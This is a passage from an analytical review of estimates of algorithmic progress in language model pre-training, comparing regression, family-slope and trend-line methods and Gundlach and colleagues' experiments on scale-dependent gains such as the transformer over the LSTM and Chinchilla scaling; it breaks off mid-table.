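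The ninefold correction requires a strongly negative λ. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and his own algebra suggests that they do. A negative λ inflates the time coefficient as well as shrinking the exponent, so the correction should be larger than ninefold. His simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year, which makes g about 0.95, and the regression estimate of p was about 0.90. If selection alone had cut the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, the true p would be about −0.75, meaning that data efficiency had roughly halved every year. That isn't credible, so most of the gap between the exponents must have another cause.

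This only partly supports the original estimate. By the same arithmetic, a selection effect that merely halved the exponent could produce the entire measured rate with almost no real progress. The regression therefore can't give a reliable rate unless researchers know roughly how scale and methods are correlated.

### Whether developers have equal methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers differ. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They converted the scores to log-odds and regressed them on the logarithm of training compute, with a separate constant for each of three periods, ten major developers and three groups of other developers.

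Each constant translates into a multiple of compute. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so a developer whose models score 0.79 higher than others at the same compute is ten times as efficient. On this measure, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

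The assumption of equal methods therefore fails both between companies and within them. But the 41-fold spread includes everything the regression leaves unexplained, not only differences in methods. Some models specialise in the skills the exam tests, and some compute figures are outsiders' estimates. The spread was 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark, which suggests that specialisation matters a lot.

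A comparison in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) shows that a model's release date can be a misleading guide to how good its training methods were. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two openly available model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A regression on date would count this as methods getting worse. Byrnes suspects that Gopher had better training text, including 20 times more books.

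The sign of the bias is uncertain. All ten major developers were more efficient than the small ones, which suggests a positive λ if the major developers also do larger training runs. But Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient. That would make λ negative, though the relationship was imprecise and not statistically significant.

Their regression removes one source of bias because its constants account for lasting differences between developers. It estimates that the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first period and the last, or about 3.4-fold a year. All of that gain had arrived by the middle period, so the average rate gives only limited support to the eight-month figure. The published coefficients also imply a shared gain of only about 2.2-fold among the major developers.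 Splitting those developers' models by size gives about 1.7-fold for the smaller half and 51-fold for the larger.

Among the best models, scale mattered most. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, or 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute accounted for a predicted rise of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and differences between developers for 0.3, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than its compute would predict. It may have been an inefficient model, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same shortfall.

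### Taking the effect of compute from a single family

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random. For researchers who must rely on published results, he suggests finding something that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their methods. A third approach is to compare models of different sizes from one family, which share the same methods and training text. Any difference in performance should then come from compute.

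Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for exactly that reason. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability score, $F_m$ is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k within each family, used it to calculate b for every model, and measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

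This removes most of the selection problem from k, but the estimate now depends on very little data. Only three model families had enough results, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama 2 gives a rate of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and they put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* points out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which may distort the estimate. The larger models had more parameters but no more data, so their results don't show what extra compute would achieve if it were balanced between the two.

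For comparison, the team also drew one line through all the models with known compute. This gave a k of 0.22 and much slower progress, 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. The team regards these lower figures as biased, because using a single line means attributing some of the effect of newer methods to compute.

### Trend lines at fixed capability

Another approach avoids estimating the effect of compute. Researchers choose a level of capability and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They plot the compute these models used against time and fit a line, whose slope is the rate of progress.

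Scher (2025), in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and set thresholds at a series of scores. His median estimate of algorithmic progress was 16 times a year, and his weighted average was about 60 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same method on their own capability scores and got a median of about 10 times a year, with estimates ranging from 2 to 400 times.

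Individual lines can give absurd results because each is based on only a few models. Scher's line for a score of 45 implied a gain of about 30,000 times a year. It began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. In a similar case from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. These gains reflect one developer being more efficient than another, rather than methods improving that much in so short a time.

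The unequal methods that cause problems for the regression therefore affect these lines too. A line tends to start with a developer that used a lot of compute to reach a new level, and it ends with the developer that later reached that level with the least compute. Errors in the compute estimates make this worse, since a model whose compute is greatly underestimated in the database will end up on the line.

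In the data from Mertens and colleagues, Google's Flan-UL2, from early 2023, scored just over 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guesses. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. According to the regression, about half of that improvement, in logarithmic terms, came from progress that all developers shared, and the rest came from Nvidia being more efficient than Google. The regression gives each company a fixed constant, so it can't distinguish a lasting advantage from recent improvement.

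Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44 times a year and left the median at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models may have been trained on the benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for this kind of progress.

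Scher uses "catch-up progress" to mean how quickly developers can reproduce a known capability with less compute. These developers can learn from the outputs of the model that got there first, and they already know the goal is achievable. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage. Their progress depends on how much better the best models could get with the same compute, so a high catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

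Ho offers a simpler test by comparing two OpenAI models trained with similar amounts of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model has 20.9 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, and only 3.6 billion are active for each token, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Yet it scores much higher on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. Ho used the relationship between compute and score among GPT models without reasoning training to estimate how much more compute the older models would need to match it. The estimate was about 40 to 4,000 times as much, which implies a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

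Equal compute removes the need to adjust for different budgets, but the result still depends on extending the older models' trend to higher scores. The benchmark also favours the newer model. MMLU came out after GPT-3, so GPT-3's developers could not have prepared for it, while the gpt-oss developers had five years. The comparison also leaves out the compute gpt-oss-20b uses to reason at length before it answers.

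### Whether agreement between the estimates means anything

Ho collected the published estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training and found error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× a year. All the estimates use data on existing models instead of new experiments. Some of the main ones are below. The lowest, from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), keeps both the data and model size fixed.

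| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Data and model size | 1.6 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of task a model can complete | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, family slopes | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, trend lines | Combined benchmark score | 10 | 2–400 |
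| Scher, trend lines | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (his overall judgement) |

Ho accepts that the evidence is "pretty shoddy" but still thinks several-fold progress a year is likely. Different approaches all allow for rapid growth, and he doubts this is a coincidence. He also cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Byrnes argues that such agreement is an illusion. He says there are "three totally different stories" behind three well-known figures: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, Amodei's 4 times a year, and the 3 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI's figure concerns the compute needed to reach a given loss in pre-training, and Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects older innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew. The figure from *The Price of Progress* concerns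 the cost of running models, and he attributes the savings mainly to distillation.

Amodei's figure probably includes engineering that makes better use of the hardware. Suppose a company gets 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and gets only 40 per cent because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the 60 per cent, they have made training 1.5 times more efficient in one sense. But anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. Published figures support Byrnes. According to a commenter on his post, large training runs used 30 to 55 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed between 2019 and 2025, with no steady rise.

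Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed for training less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, not counting the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. He checked this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. This 600-fold fall is equivalent to halving every nine months.

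Byrnes suggests a breakdown of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from engineering, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two would reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold in total, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. He guessed these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it. He also says he is not an expert in the subject.

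His objection is correct for the three figures he chose, but it applies less to the estimates in the table, because most of them do measure training compute. The agreement among these estimates is still weaker evidence than it appears, because they share so much data. Several use Epoch AI's compute figures, and two take the effect of compute partly from Llama 3.1. Their ranges are also so wide that they would overlap even if the true rates were very different. Together, the estimates make it likely that developers can reproduce a given benchmark score with several times less compute each year. They are much weaker evidence that learning algorithms improve that fast, and the one estimate that keeps data and model size fixed is far lower.

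Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year is much higher than Byrnes's 30 per cent, partly because it includes better data and post-training. Byrnes agrees that reasoning training was important but doesn't think efficiency is a useful measure of it. One commenter disagreed because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, so the benefit can be measured in compute.

Ho's own estimate of 10 times a year implies that methods became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he says "seems crazy" for two models with fairly similar designs. Missing data could partly explain such high estimates. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on post-training, so most of these studies count its benefits in the benchmark scores but leave its compute out of the training total. As post-training takes up a larger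 share of compute, this omission will make progress look faster than it is.

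## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All the estimates so far rely on models that developers had already built, so the researchers could not choose which methods a model used or how much compute went into it. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models. They measured how much compute individual innovations save and checked whether the savings add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. In small training runs, the savings fell far short. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from two innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger runs. If they are right, much of the gain that seemed to come from a steady supply of new methods came from using a couple of existing ones in larger training runs.

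### Removing innovations one at a time

The ablations began with a small transformer made of parts that are standard today. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested five parts:

- the activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its input
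- the positional encoding, which gives the network the order of the tokens
- normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range
- the schedule by which the learning rate changes during training
- the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments of the parameters

Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than half. Normalization and the optimizer saved the most, the activation function and the positional encoding saved a little, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. Better normalization and schedules also make training less likely to fail, a benefit that a count of operations doesn't measure.

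The savings from separate innovations don't simply multiply. Going from an LSTM to a transformer with all the newer parts made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas the product of the individual gains is 21.7. One likely reason is that innovations overlap. If a better optimizer and better normalization both make training more stable, adding the second will help less once the first is in place. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses the first version of the paper, the individual gains from changes made after the original transformer multiply to 3.5 times, but the combined gain was only 1.3 times. Multiplying the speed-ups reported in separate papers will therefore probably give far too high a total.

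Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of three other gains from the literature because they could not easily test them. The estimates are about 3 times for better training data and about 1.6 times for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The third is 2 times for mixture-of-experts, a design that splits parts of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying these three gains by 7.9 gives about 76, and 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger than that.

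### Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs

To see whether larger runs would close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four parts reverted to older versions, and an LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team trained every model on C4, a collection of web text, with the same tokenizer. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula for how the best learning rate changes with size.

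They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the remaining reducible loss to a power law in compute, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$.

| Design | Coefficient A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
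| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

With these exponents, ten times more compute removes about 19 per cent of the modern transformer's reducible loss but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's. The LSTM therefore falls further behind with every increase in budget. Setting the two power laws equal gives the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer that uses compute C:

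$$G(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx 9.4\times10^{-6}\; C^{\,0.388}$$

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If C is the LSTM's compute instead, the gain is smaller and grows by a factor of only 1.9 for each tenfold increase. The published coefficients give these values:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the transformer uses this budget | Gain if the LSTM uses this budget |
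|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | 93 |
| 10²² | 3,200 | 340 |
| 10²⁴ | 19,000 | 1,200 |

Only the top of this table is close to the range the team observed. They report gains of 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times at 2.5, where the fits give about 7 and 25. So the gain rose with scale in the experiments, though over a narrow range.

They extrapolate a gain of about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared. They describe this as slightly above earlier estimates and attribute a figure of 60 times to Ho and colleagues. But the estimates Ho and colleagues published were only 7.2 and 9.6 times, and came from a formula that kept the gain almost the same at every scale.

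The modern and retro transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate, with fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the newer parts are scale-invariant, but the fits don't quite support this. The difference between the exponents is larger than their statistical error, which is at most 0.001. Taken literally, the fits make the modern transformer about 1.1 times as efficient as the retro one at 10¹⁶ FLOP and twice as efficient at 10²² FLOP. The difference is still far smaller than the gap between either transformer and the LSTM. A separate comparison of two optimizers, AdamW and the older SGD, found little difference in how they scale, although the SGD runs were less stable.

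### Dividing compute between the model and its data

The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and it leaves the architecture unchanged. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced that advice in 2022, increases parameters and data at about the same rate. Later researchers attributed the error in the 2020 rule to the study's use of small models, its failure to count some parameters, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

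In terms of compute, the Kaplan rule is

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

Gundlach and colleagues treat Hoffmann's scaling law as the truth and calculate the loss that a developer would get by following the Kaplan rule. They then find how little compute would reach the same loss if the developer divided it in the best way. The ratio of the two budgets is the saving:

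$$M(C) = 1.85\times10^{-20}\; C\left(\frac{28{,}737.9}{C^{0.2482}}+\frac{20.337}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

Inside the brackets, the first term is the error from having too few parameters and the second is the error from having too little data. The data term shrinks very slowly, because the Kaplan rule adds so little text as budgets grow. The formulas give these results:

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla scaling | Saving |
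|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 650 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

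The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge as compute increases. This innovation depends on scale in a different way from the transformer, because developers who follow the Kaplan rule are making a mistake that wastes more compute as their training runs grow, rather than using a worse design.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and Chinchilla scaling afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many models followed, so their result shows how much the correction could have saved, and the actual saving may have been smaller. The revised estimate from Ho and colleagues was much lower, at 1.25 to 1.6 times even for models as large as PaLM.

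### Adding up the gains to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues had to choose a budget for each year. They used the trend for notable AI models, whose training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which gives 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023. (The largest runs that year used far more.) At that budget they estimate the following gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
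|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant innovations, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Because gains multiply, each change's share is calculated as a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The first two changes together give a gain of 1,309 times, or 88 per cent of the total of 3,360 times on this measure. The total works out to about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, a halving time of a little over 11 months. It is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations they didn't study could explain the difference.

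The Chinchilla figure affects only how the gain is split between the first two rows. The team trained the retro transformer with a near-optimal balance of parameters and data, found its gain over the LSTM, and divided that gain by 3.7 to get the gain for a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule. If Chinchilla scaling actually saved a factor of 1.5, the first row would rise to about 870 and the total would stay the same.

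The estimated gain depends much more on whether the LSTM or the transformer uses the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain at the older method's compute, but their published fits reproduce the 2023 figures only if the transformer uses this budget. If the LSTM used it, the first two changes would give a gain of about 230 times instead of 1,309 times, and the total gain would be about 600 times.

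The 88 per cent figure also covers only the gains that the team counted. The team left out the literature estimates for data and tokenizers because it considered them too uncertain. Including those estimates, 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenizers, would raise the total gain to about 17,000 times and cut the share of the two scale-dependent changes to 74 per cent. Progress would still be concentrated in very few innovations, but the reconstruction can't show that better data mattered little.

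Earlier versions gave higher totals. The first put the total for 2023 at 6,930 times, and the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still has that figure. The first version also attributed 91 per cent of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes, though that share was for the larger budgets of 2025. Between versions, the team changed some of the training settings, including the batch size, which it raised from 64 to 128. The measured gain in small runs rose from 6.28 to 7.9 times while the extrapolated total fell by half, which suggests that the total depends heavily on the fitted slopes.

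Forethought, a research organisation, used the first version to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training compute had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, the estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, or a doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the transformer. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

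### How far the fits can stretch

The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017. Epoch AI pointed out that the runs in the first version ended at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to 10²³ FLOP. This is an extrapolation of at least five orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. To match the retro transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need 1,309 times as much compute, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fitted curve therefore has to hold for more than seven orders of magnitude of compute beyond the LSTMs trained for this study. The team report direct comparisons only down to a reducible loss of 2.5, and the LSTM would have to reach about 0.8.

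Nobody knows whether the curve holds that far. A power law explains 98 per cent of the variation in the LSTM runs, but a slight bend would be hard to see over such a short range. The fits also assume that the LSTM and the transformer approach the same irreducible loss. The LSTM's limited memory might prevent it from reaching that loss, in which case the gain at large budgets would be greater than estimated.

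Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the exponents by making it 25 per cent smaller or larger. They did this in two ways:

| What stays fixed | Total if the gap is 25% smaller | Published total | Total if the gap is 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 3,360 | 35,860 |
| The LSTM's coefficient A | 17 | 3,360 | 2.16 million |

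Keeping the coefficient fixed pivots the curve at a budget of one FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the team have data, the pivoted curve's reducible loss is off by more than 20 per cent. The range from 17 to 2.16 million therefore mostly covers curves that the experiments have already ruled out. The range from 485 to 35,860 is fairer because its curves still pass through a measured point.

Even that range is very wide. Its upper end is above 22,000, so the remaining 6.5-fold gap could easily be an extrapolation error rather than a missing innovation. The 22,000 figure is itself so uncertain that coming close to it confirms little. The finding that most of the gain comes from the two scale-dependent changes is less sensitive to this uncertainty. If the other innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, those two changes account for about 85 per cent of the logarithmic gain when the total gain is 485-fold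 and 91 per cent when it is 35,860-fold.

A variation of 25 per cent may be too large, since it changes the LSTM's exponent by about 0.0065, several times the statistical error of 0.001. But the statistical error assumes that the team trained each model as well as possible, and even an error of 0.001 changes the total by a factor of about 1.4. Refitting everything with values of the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect on the total.

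### Whether the LSTM was a fair baseline

Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. They took most of their settings from a 2017 study of carefully tuned LSTMs, and they also tried to improve the older design's performance themselves. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They used one layer after finding that two layers did worse at every size and improved more slowly with scale.

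The comparison may still be uneven. The LSTM's weight updates were calculated over stretches of 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from 128 at once, which could have prevented the LSTM from learning longer patterns. But 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and a transformer's main strength is its direct access to text from much further back, so the experiments may also have understated its advantage.

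The LSTM's loss falls so slowly with compute that lowering its reducible loss by 10 per cent at every size would cut the transformer's gain by a factor of almost five. The exponents would not change, so the gain would still grow with scale. Better settings that mainly helped the larger LSTMs would weaken the argument more, because they would narrow the gap between the exponents.

Badly tuned baselines have misled this field before. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and finds that many claimed speed-ups over AdamW came from not tuning AdamW properly. The real speed-ups were small and shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar case, in which SGD looked much worse than Adam for training transformers until researchers found the right settings.

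A newer recurrent design shows that recurrence itself is not the problem. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised relative of the LSTM whose compute use grows in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, uses compute that grows with the square of the length. They trained 672 models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every compute budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Llama 2-style transformer.

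Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM performs better because it uses less compute to relate tokens to each other, which leaves more for a larger model. Most of their runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. xLSTM has a different internal structure from the LSTM of 2012 and borrows parts of the transformer's, so its results don't vindicate the older design. They do mean that the extrapolated gain of 1,309 times applies to that design and its training recipe, and can't be generalized to all recurrent networks.

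### Evidence from other innovations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had proposed the same basic distinction before these experiments, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They called an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large runs. They put the transformer in the compute-dependent group and used published machine translation results to estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold. The smaller of two transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to do at least as well as an earlier system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. The larger used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain.

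These results are a rough check on the extrapolation because they use larger budgets than the scaling experiments. At the same two budgets, the fits for the retro transformer and the LSTM give gains of about 90 and 175 times, three to four times higher than the translation results. Some disagreement was likely, since the task is different and the older translation systems were probably better than a plain LSTM. Both sets of gains are still well above the 7.9 times measured in small runs.

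Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one change at a time and counted the training steps needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below one means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
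| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps signals within a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encodes the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | FlashAttention speeds up the same calculation on the chip | 3.48 | 1.80 |

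Sanderson and colleagues had classified the two attention changes as compute-dependent, and both helped more in the larger model, as they predicted. But the changes they had classified as compute-independent helped less. They describe the individual declines as slight, though the combined gain in the last row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. By their definition, these changes seem to depend on scale too, but they help less as models grow, which makes them less useful to large developers.

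The experiments are too limited to establish either trend. Two model sizes so close together aren't enough to estimate a scaling exponent. The team also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, though full training takes about 600,000, so a change that mainly speeds up early learning would look better than it is. Some of the published numbers also conflict. In the larger model, both attention changes reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least one under the team's definition.

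The interactions differ from those Gundlach and colleagues found. In the smaller model, the individual gains in the last row multiply to about 3.65, close to the measured 3.48. So a few innovations together can give nearly the product of their individual gains, and the large shortfall from 21.7 to 7.9 may depend on which changes researchers combine and how many.

There is much better evidence that the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense transformers grows with compute, following a power law. The advantage also grows as the model uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. At 10²² FLOP, their formula predicts a gain of more than 7 times for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts.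 Gundlach and colleagues instead assume that mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency at every scale.

Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study that found a roughly 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and concludes that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much of past progress depends on scale.

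Replacing the assumed mixture-of-experts gain of 2 times with 7 times would raise the reconstructed total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, a little more than half of 22,000. A gain of 7 times is probably too high for 2023, because it requires a very sparse design that Tian and colleagues optimised in 2025. It would also make mixture-of-experts the third innovation with a large gain that depends on scale, after the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

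*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports design changes whose compute savings increased with scale, including model growth, in which the network gets larger during training. Until recently, many researchers believed that a new design could lower the whole loss curve but hardly ever change its slope. These further exceptions make the transformer's steeper slope less of an anomaly, although the paper includes no new measurement of the LSTM.

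*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found innovations that favour large runs because they were scaling up and looking for methods that would work at scale. In that case, the concentration of past gains in scale-dependent innovations partly reflects what developers were trying to achieve. Scale may not explain everything, however. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better training data, the factor that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, is a more natural explanation for that improvement.

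## Why the measured rate depends on the comparison model

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model researchers compare with and how much compute they give it. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of models that all use the same methods.

### One series of models, two rates

Suppose a company trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows in line with the historical trend. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year, equivalent to a halving time of 17 months. Compared with a dense transformer, the gain stays at 2 times every year, so the rate of progress is zero.

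Both rates are correct, even though nobody invented anything during the series. The gain over the LSTM rises because the LSTM makes poorer use of extra compute. To match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more, so the gain rises 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. After ten years of growth at 63 per cent a year, the gain would be more than 130 times its starting value, entirely because of larger compute budgets.

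Byrnes gives a simpler version. Suppose a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement over seven years, or about 39 per cent a year, even if developers had trained the same transformer throughout. He thinks the eight-month halving time mostly reflects growth of this kind.

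That isn't certain, because a regression doesn't compare every model with an LSTM. Ho and colleagues' dataset includes many transformers from different years, and if the later ones were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit could in principle show it. But later models usually had more compute, and the preferred formula gives LSTMs and transformers the same scaling exponents, so the fit can easily attribute the transformer's steeper curve to time. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few innovations. He sees no clean way to compare the older estimates with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because they measure somewhat different things.

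The zero in this example also depends on mixture-of-experts saving the same factor of 2 at every scale. The formula fitted by Tian and colleagues implies that, for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as in the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain over a dense transformer would grow by about 15 per cent a year, and the two reference models would still give very different rates.

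### Which model has the fixed budget

Even after choosing the LSTM as the reference, researchers must decide whether to fix its compute or the transformer's. The table uses the published fits for the LSTM and the modern dense transformer, with the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Model that uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Compute the other model needs (FLOP) | Reducible loss both reach | Gain |
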